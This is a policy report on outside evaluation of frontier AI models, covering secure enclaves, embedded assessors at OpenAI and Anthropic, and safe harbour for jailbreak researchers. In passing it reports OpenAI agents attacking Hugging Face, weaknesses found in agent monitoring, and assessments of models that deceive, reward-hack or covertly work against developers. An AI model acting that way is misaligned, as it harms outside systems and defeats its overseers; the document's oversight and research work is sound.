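Fine-tuning is the worst-rated form of access, but it may also be among the easiest to contain. If an assessor fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes that copy, a backdoor planted in it never reaches users. Containment matters here because fine-tuning has the best experimental support of any form of deeper access.

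Hurel and colleagues pair the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls, and developers and assessors jointly responsible for nearly everything else. Their list has no separate entry for tampering with the model, but under jailbreaks it includes "sandboxed" fine-tuning, which confines the modified model to an isolated environment.

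The framework is a useful checklist, but its ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real examples come from outside model evaluation. Only the LLaMA leak involved researchers who had received a model from its developer. Companies disclose few incidents, so this is weak evidence of safety, but it gives little support to the idea that assessors are a leading cause of leaks. The study also leaves out tests by government regulators. Its biggest gap is that it rates the danger of granting each kind of access but not the danger of refusing it.

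### Structured access through an interface

Structured access lets an assessor study a model that stays on the developer's servers. The assessor sends a prompt, a set of training examples or a request for the activations at a certain layer. The server processes the request and returns the result without releasing the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when the assessor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

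Developers already use simpler versions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with government testers, but no outside evaluator had piloted the white-box version on a closed model by January 2026.

This security makes the assessor dependent on the developer, which has to build and maintain each function and decide how many requests to allow. Some security measures also conflict with good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns for signs of copying, but an assessor looking for a rare failure may need thousands of similar queries, which could look very much like distillation. Registering the test beforehand would let the developer distinguish it from distillation.

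### Secure enclaves

Assessors also have secrets, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues for "mutual privacy", which protects both the developer and the assessor.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. In a test of an AI model, it works as follows:

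1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that outsiders can verify.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. The developer and the assessor check that the fingerprints match software they trust.
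4. The developer sends in the weights and the assessor sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved.
5. The assessor receives the scores, and the enclave shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

The code may itself contain trade secrets. Either side can hide parts of its code if the enclave restricts those parts to an agreed list of basic operations, none of which can send data out.

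#### The pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the rehearsal, which used the old public model GPT-2 and a five-row test set in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took about 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took 71 seconds. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable if the design were secret.

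The 2026 pilot tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The research institute AVERI supplied private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, which tried to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

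In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that the method removes an old compromise, in which either the testers revealed their questions or the developer handed over its weights. In practice the testers usually revealed their questions, because an ordinary interface already hides the weights. The pilot therefore did more to protect the testers' questions than to deepen their access. That protection is still valuable, given the research Trask and colleagues cite, which found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

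The testers had to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker would not collude against them. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud. The signed fingerprints are meant to protect testers even when the model's owner runs the cloud, but a separate cloud provider would be more reassuring.

#### What enclaves cost

Running a model in an enclave slows it modestly. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on an H100 of 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once, but 15.4% when it handles one at a time. Enclaves are therefore better suited to thousands of prepared questions, which can run in parallel, than to a slow conversation.

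Inflexibility is a bigger problem, because an enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, while a red team changes its approach after each answer. Large frontier models also need many chips, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Flash Lite is a lightweight model, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for the largest models.

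Enclaves can also fail because of the software around them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a system built on enclaves. The system loaded some settings after the chip had fingerprinted the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the system run harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Before relying on an enclave, both sides should have an outside specialist examine the whole system.

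Other methods are further from practical use. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model gave a particular answer. *FlashProve-Next* reports that an earlier system of this kind took about 72 times as long as ordinary prompt processing for a model with 400 billion parameters. NIST is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

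### Rooms, accounts and people

Much of the risk comes from people and passwords, and the remedies are familiar from other industries. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how far the threat depends on deliberate intent. An access key accidentally posted online scores lowest on both, and a spying campaign by a well-funded state scores highest. An expiry date on the key deals with the accident and costs the assessor almost nothing, while protection against a state is much more expensive.

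| Measure | What it protects | Cost to the assessor | Use with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site rooms and company devices | Documents, code and other design secrets | Travel, unfamiliar tools, less privacy from the developer | Some embedded assessors now work inside developers |
| Staff vetting | Hazardous knowledge and safeguard details | Delays and a smaller choice of staff | OpenAI vets security researchers for less restricted models |
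| Limited, temporary accounts with logs | Every kind of secret, mainly against stolen or forgotten passwords | A new request whenever an unexpected lead appears | Assessors' access is often brief, but public accounts say little about these controls |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Secrets that staff remember | Limits on discussion and publication | OpenAI's assessors sign them |

**On-site work.** *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs technical systems that can serve many more testers than secure facilities can. Tlaie and Farrell still prefer on-site work for security, but considered it unfeasible for now because no international body oversees AI and governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. This objection is strong against compulsory inspections across borders but weaker against voluntary visits, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend in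 the meantime and which have since taken place as embedded assessments.

**Vetting.** OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity and trustworthiness of people who want more permissive models for defensive security work. Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. A protocol should include published vetting criteria and a way for assessors to appeal. Otherwise, a developer could use security checks to exclude its critics.

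Assessors' accounts should follow "least privilege", which means that each person can open only what their task requires. Each account should expire when the test ends, and a log should record which files each person opened and what they did with them. These controls work badly if the developer defines the task too narrowly. An assessor who finds an odd result in one internal report may need three others to explain it, so the protocol should set a deadline for answering requests for more material.

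**Non-disclosure agreements.** An agreement can deter a leak and make it easier to punish, but can't reverse one. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality terms must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. The agreement should therefore name the authorities that staff may approach without the developer's permission about a serious danger.

### Can security and rigour go together?

*Expanding External Access* concludes that companies can probably manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use. This is convincing for model weights, because an assessor can query or fine-tune a model, and in principle examine its activations, without taking a copy. Enclaves can also keep the weights secret from the assessor and the test questions secret from the company, at least for a small model and a fixed test. In these cases, general security concerns aren't a good reason to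 refuse access.

The claim is less convincing for knowledge that the assessor needs to do the work. A biologist has to read a model's advice to judge whether it would help make a weapon, and a red team can't help fix a safeguard without learning how it fails. An enclave could return only a score, but the assessor would then have to trust an automatic grader in fields where such graders are least reliable. In these cases, security measures can limit how many people learn dangerous information, but can't keep it from everyone.

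Record keeping also involves a conflict, because deleting old transcripts protects them from theft but can hide incidents. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require assessors to destroy data. But Anthropic found its January 2026 incident only in August, by searching transcripts. If both sides had deleted the transcripts after a month, nobody would have known about the incident. It would be better to delete the assessor's working copies promptly and keep one encrypted archive that neither side could open or delete alone.

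The hardest conflict arises when assessors serve several developers, because some of the information they carry between companies is useful. When a badly configured test let models reach real systems, other customers using the same kind of test needed to know, and a strict ban on sharing would have kept the warning from them. A firm could assign separate staff to each developer, but a small nonprofit may have only one specialist in a subject. The agreement should protect training methods and other commercial secrets but expressly allow assessors to disclose faults in their own tests. It should also expressly allow them to share general lessons about safety failures once the affected developer has had time to respond.

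Security also costs assessors money. Hurel and colleagues suggest checking each assessor's security before granting access. If every developer sets a different standard, only large firms will be able to meet them all. A common standard, with one security check that several developers accept, would reduce the cost.

Developers will still sometimes have good reasons to refuse access. The protocol can require them to say which secret they fear losing, how it could leak and why a safer form of access wouldn't work. An assessor can answer an objection that specific. If a developer fears that the model's weights will leak, for example, the assessor can offer to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers.

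## Assessors who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, staff from an outside organisation work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. They can examine how the company trains, monitors and uses its models, which a test of the finished product mostly can't show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, released by the AI policy institute GovAI on 21 September 2026, argues that such assessments suit risks that depend on a developer's internal practices. It also argues that embedding assessors lets a developer give them deeper access under stronger security controls, presumably because they use the company's own rooms and machines.

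### What makes an assessment embedded

In an ordinary outside test, the assessor gets access to a model and makes a claim about what it can do. OpenAI said outside teams tested GPT-5 this way, applying their own methods to capabilities such as hacking or planning laboratory work. An embedded assessor can also study the company, for example by checking whether the monitoring software covers every AI agent that employees use, or whether a training method rewards deception.

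An assessor who works inside a company should have some say over the question and be free to publish a conclusion the company dislikes. A contractor may sit in the same office and read the same files, but the client sets the contractor's task and decides what happens to the result. Assessors also differ from inspectors, who have legal authority, so the company can't refuse them entry or pick somebody more agreeable. The embedded assessments of 2026 rest on agreements, and a developer that dislikes the findings can decline to sign the next one.

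Earlier in 2026, METR did something close to this using material that companies sent it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of release schedules. The weakness of this arrangement is that the assessor mostly sees what the company sends. The report also drew on a recent embedded red-teaming exercise, so embedded assessment predates the public promises of September.

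### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Embedded evaluators were the first step in the plan, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to Boise State Public Radio, after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

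Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. GovAI's paper describes it as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. An ordinary researcher at an AI company, for example, could see the code that trains and monitors the models, the documents and records about them, and colleagues' messages to each other, and could talk to anyone willing. The researcher could also follow a lead from one of these sources to the next without asking permission each time.

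TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example of why inside access matters, given by John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Suppose a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test unless they can see the training data and evaluation logs. An assessor with an employee's access would search the training data for similar tests, find out when they were added, and ask the engineer who added them why. The explanation may be innocent, but if each step needs a separate request, a short assessment could end before the assessor hears it.

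"Employee-like" is also ambiguous because companies don't show everything to every employee. An October proposal from METR, quoted by Mother Jones, offers a better standard. Ideally, assessors would get about as much access to code and infrastructure, including training and simulation software, as a staff researcher working on the same kind of problem. This standard ties access to the work, so it doesn't cover unrelated records such as payroll. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo Research also wants assurance that assessors can see all relevant data, records and documents, even if the developer would rather hide unfavourable information.

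Apollo Research's *Principles* warned that the pledges might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions. It proposed organising each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the assessor would try to verify or refute.

### OpenAI's principles for assessors

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar approach in OpenAI's own document of 22 September, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, with its assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, with the remaining risk acknowledged.

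The document calls for assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether the team followed its conditions, and whether training methods reward deception or getting round restrictions. It also calls for grey-box tests of safeguards against jailbreaks and against misuse in hacking and biology, and for authorised tests of how agents deal with access controls under realistic conditions. Under the seven principles that govern the work, the company has time to fix problems before publication and can request redactions.

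Claims make an assessment easier to judge because a specific statement such as "training did not reward deception" can be wrong, unlike "We take deception seriously." But the developer writes the claims, and they may not cover the most awkward question. Ahmad's document says that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and find risks OpenAI may have missed. To do that, an assessor needs the right to add its own claims and to say publicly which claims the company declined to have examined.

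GovAI's recommendations go further than OpenAI's on timing. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating concerns. It also recommends that assessments cover, from the start, how the company monitors the agents it uses internally, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models, meaning whether they do what their developer intends.

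### Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI had let outside researchers in before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system, CNA reported in October. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

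The two assessors found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security controls for AI agents. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. The findings therefore don't describe OpenAI's current monitoring, but they are good evidence for having assessors work inside the company. The work took three weeks, and the assessors could not have studied OpenAI's internal code by prompting its public product.

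OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave the company the right to redact sensitive information. Some caution is sensible, since a detailed account of how to escape monitoring would help people who want to misuse it, and possibly future models that train on it. It is harder to defend barring METR and Redwood from independently disclosing the redactions, which they could do in some earlier evaluations. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether the company removed a line of code or a conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

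The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more urgent and involved less time on site. Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit did the work, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days across the three of them.

They had far more material than three people could read in that time. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together.

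Mother Jones concluded that this was not exactly a complete study. That is fair, and the investigators said so themselves, but a partial account from outsiders was still more useful than OpenAI's account alone. The experience also shows that assessors need both access to the files and enough days to read a sensible sample by hand and compare it with their AI tools' output. This need will grow as companies hand over larger archives of what their agents did.

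Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a convincing criticism of late testing. According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers go further and say that permanent outside observers inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The summer's work can't support that claim, because the monitoring pilot began on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. An assessor who studies training records would probably notice a worrying pattern sooner than an outsider, but would have to be looking at the right run and have someone to warn.

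### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. Its post includes protocols on scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, employee discussions and attestation, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the work would also support its commitments under the September White House accord.

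The four organisations have different tasks. Several involve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Relevant code and training data, records of training runs, checkpoints, monitoring systems |
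| Goodfire | The internals of models in training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; then, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many old transcripts, safety-case documents |

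Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is two years of one person's work, far more than the Hugging Face investigators had. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project and sets out its terms in unusual detail. The table below combines these terms with what Apollo Research has said about its own, partly as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and by Mowshowitz.

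| Term | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Length | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Staff approval | OpenAI approves each Transluce assessor and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Limits on access | Apollo Research: only agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: can ask for more as it goes, but OpenAI decides |
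| Talks with employees | Apollo Research: only employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Attestation | Apollo Research needs one to publish what it learned from employees, unless it can establish the fact independently |
| Pay | Transluce accepts none; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Apollo Research: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
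| Publication | Apollo Research: two reports. Goodfire: findings as the work progresses. Transluce: a report on released models only |
| Appeal | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

These terms are clearly better than the summer pilot's in that Apollo Research and Transluce can both say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will also report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference the refusal made. A reader who knows that an assessor asked for the monitoring logs and didn't get them can give less weight to a clean result.

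#### What an employee says

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. Under the attestation rule, Apollo Research can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI to attest to it formally, or it can look for proof in the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

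There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and a published remark could identify the person who made it. But the rule makes an interview useful mainly as a lead, and assessors need access to follow it up. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and Apollo Research can see only the models and periods agreed beforehand. If the relevant week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may be unable to follow up the engineer's remark. The protocol should therefore let an assessor extend the period when an interview gives a specific reason to do so.

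OpenAI's control over who talks to the assessors makes the problem worse. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI to raise it with the assessors. A better arrangement would let the assessors choose interviewees from a staff list. OpenAI could refuse individual names if it gave a reason, and the final report would include the number of refusals.

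#### Models that never leave the building

Transluce's agreement gives it access to at least one internal-only model but prevents it from publishing any results about such models. That restriction undercuts a main reason for embedding assessors: catching problems while a model is still in internal use. The public could read that OpenAI's tests work well on an earlier model while Transluce knew that they were failing on the new one.

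The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so a warning about an internal model would at least reach people who oversee the company. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation and does not have to report to the public. A ban on describing an unreleased model may be fair for a few months. It should end when the company releases the model, and it should not stop assessors from saying, without details, that they have found a serious problem.

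#### Goodfire and METR

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI says that Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might one day buy it. The work could be very useful, but it is closer to contract work than to external scrutiny, and OpenAI should not count it as evidence that outsiders have checked its safety.

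METR has more freedom over its questions. Within the chosen training run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and decides what to search for and which experiments to run. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which is hard with a list of questions that OpenAI has approved. The scope of the second assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

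METR examines only one run, the largest. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. Starting with the largest run is sensible because it probably produces the most capable model, but a clean result there would provide little evidence about smaller runs with riskier training environments.

#### What falls between the assessors

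Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Different terms are not suspicious in themselves, because someone studying a model's internals needs different tools from someone reviewing test results. OpenAI had also said in September that it expected several assessors to divide a safety case according to their expertise.

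The greater danger is that nobody examines the whole company. Under the November agreements, assessors give plenty of attention to alignment and some to monitoring. None of the four focuses mainly on the remaining area on GovAI's list, the security controls and permissions on internal agents, although the summer pilot found problems there. Assigning one assessor to map what the others have not examined would take little extra work.

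### Do the agreements keep the promise?

Transluce writes that its access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence, because an assessor has little reason to understate the access behind its own report.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", and added that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

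Tomek Korbak wrote that the programme contradicts Altman's pledge and treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks, according to a paraphrase of his post in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. He is well placed to judge, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack and has since left the company. His description of auditors as contractors fits Goodfire best and METR least, since METR chooses its own lines of inquiry.

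Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge of 12 September, which makes him suspect that the company is retreating from the stronger promise to the weaker one. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to something broader.

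The published terms support the critics. OpenAI offers much of what an employee could use, but each assessor gets only the access needed to answer its agreed question. Assessors need OpenAI's approval to talk to staff and have no access to internal messages. These terms seem to fall short even of METR's narrower standard, since an employee studying deception in a model could presumably message a colleague on another team without the company's approval.

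OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said on X that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims.

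The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot. It explains why the agreements differ and why some terms are clumsy, but not why OpenAI chose terms so much narrower than its own promise. The word "employee" in that promise had already set a rough standard. GovAI and Apollo Research had also published detailed proposals by the end of September, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, an existing standard for evaluators.

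A better defence of OpenAI is that some limits protect legitimate interests. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, CNA reported. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Slack also contains personal conversations and much else unrelated to safety. Employees might write less frankly if they knew outsiders were reading, and then the company's own safety staff would learn less too.

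These concerns justify narrower access to messages, but not a ban. An assessor could use the company's devices to search the channels that discuss a particular training run, with every search logged. OpenAI could remove personal material first. The concern about rivals hardly applies to interviews, since an assessor who already has the training data and source code learns few more trade secrets by talking to the engineer who wrote the code.

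### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic put assessors inside the company before OpenAI did. It announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September and employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October, a month before OpenAI's agreements. By early December, Anthropic's programme included both Accenture and METR. TecnoAndroid credits Anthropic with the idea but described OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on it.

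METR's November analysis of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work is the best indication so far of what readers can gain from private access. It corrected the impression left by the company's public risk report within three months of the report's release in August, soon enough to matter. The analysis also drew wider attention and, according to Boise State Public Radio, raised concern about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously.

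On this record, Anthropic is closer to its pledge than OpenAI, but it also uses "employee-like" as a label, and its redactions limited what METR could publish. To compare the two, readers would need to know who approves the assessors at both companies, whom they can interview, which messages they can read, and what they may say about unreleased models. The companies could agree to publish these terms on one standard form without revealing any secrets.

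### What the next agreements could change

The first round is short. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public. None of the first-phase tasks covers that decision directly, so an assessor could find that every test was sound and every monitor worked without learning whether a bad result had ever delayed a launch. To find out, Transluce would need records of past release decisions and interviews with the people who made them, including those who argued against a release and were overruled.

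## Safe harbour for independent researchers

The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic work under agreements that specify what they may do. Independent researchers have only the public product's terms of service, which usually forbid the prompts a red team has to use.

A legal safe harbour protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. A developer can offer one without the other, for example by promising not to sue researchers but still suspending their accounts.

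| Arrangement | What the tester gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits or prosecution | The developer can still close the account |
| Technical safe harbour | An account that stays open, or reopens after a review | The developer can still sue |
| Contract with an assessor | Permission for one agreed test | Nobody else may run the test |
| Bug bounty | Payment for flaws that the company accepts | Legal protection depends on the bounty's terms |
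| Researcher-access programme | Free credits or deeper access | The developer chooses who gets in |
| Liability shield in some US state bills | Nothing | It protects developers who accept audits |

These arrangements can overlap. AISI, for instance, had a technical safe harbour when OpenAI switched off account bans for its tests, while an independent researcher trying the same attacks would have risked a ban.

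### What researchers risk

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), company policies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security.

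#### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were reasonable. The documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He and Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

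Careful testing makes suspension more likely, because finding a rare failure can take hundreds of tries, which monitoring software may wrongly flag as misuse. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith hackers, cites a study of automated jailbreaks by Deng and colleagues, who wrote that they had run only a small experiment because of rate limits and the risk of suspension.

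Longpre and colleagues also report that uncertainty encourages researchers to study milder attacks and share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many prefer models such as Meta's Llama, which they can download and test on their own computers without risking an account. These observations come from informal discussions among people who went ahead with safety research, so they can't show how many others gave up.

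#### Two US laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law, allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Many violations are also crimes. A paying customer is allowed to use a chatbot, but sending forbidden prompts may exceed that permission. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated.

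They point out that companies have used the CFAA against security researchers, but their closest example involving a language model is a dispute between two companies. OpenAI tried to have the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. This is very different from suing an academic over a safety study, but academics could reasonably worry when a leading developer describes probing its model as hacking.

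Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, which can include computer programs. Researchers therefore worried that they might break this law by getting round a safety filter, a rate limit or an account ban.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must design the work to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

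The policy is valuable, but it has three gaps for AI researchers. First, it guides federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing. Second, the department can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Third, it covers security flaws, while much AI research looks for other kinds of failure, such as a chatbot giving worse housing advice to Black users.

HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other organisations, asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. After the copyright ruling of October 2024, the Hacking Policy Council noted that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. Without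 further guidance from the department, HackerOne launched its own framework in January 2026.

### The 2024 copyright ruling

Every three years, the US government considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. One exemption already covered good-faith security research, but AI researchers doubted that it applied to research on problems such as bias. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and a group of academics then asked for a wider one for research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output.

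The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents called the request far too broad. Two organisations concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it could apply to any disc player containing AI. They and another group of opponents also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to override.

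The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, largely agreed with that last argument. In the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research socially important and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who had the final say, accepted her recommendation on 28 October 2024.

The Register found that section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. A company that runs a closed online service can suspend users whatever copyright law says. She also found that most of the conduct the researchers described probably isn't circumvention at all:

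- **Accounts.** Breaking into a password system could violate section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban doesn't, because the researcher still enters valid login details.
- **Rate limits.** A rate limit asks users to hold back, while an access control in the legal sense requires a password or something similar. A program that waits longer after each refusal is trying to comply with the limit.
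- **Jailbreak prompts.** These also fall outside section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. One of its two authors, Harley Geiger, had argued the Hacking Policy Council's case at the hearing.

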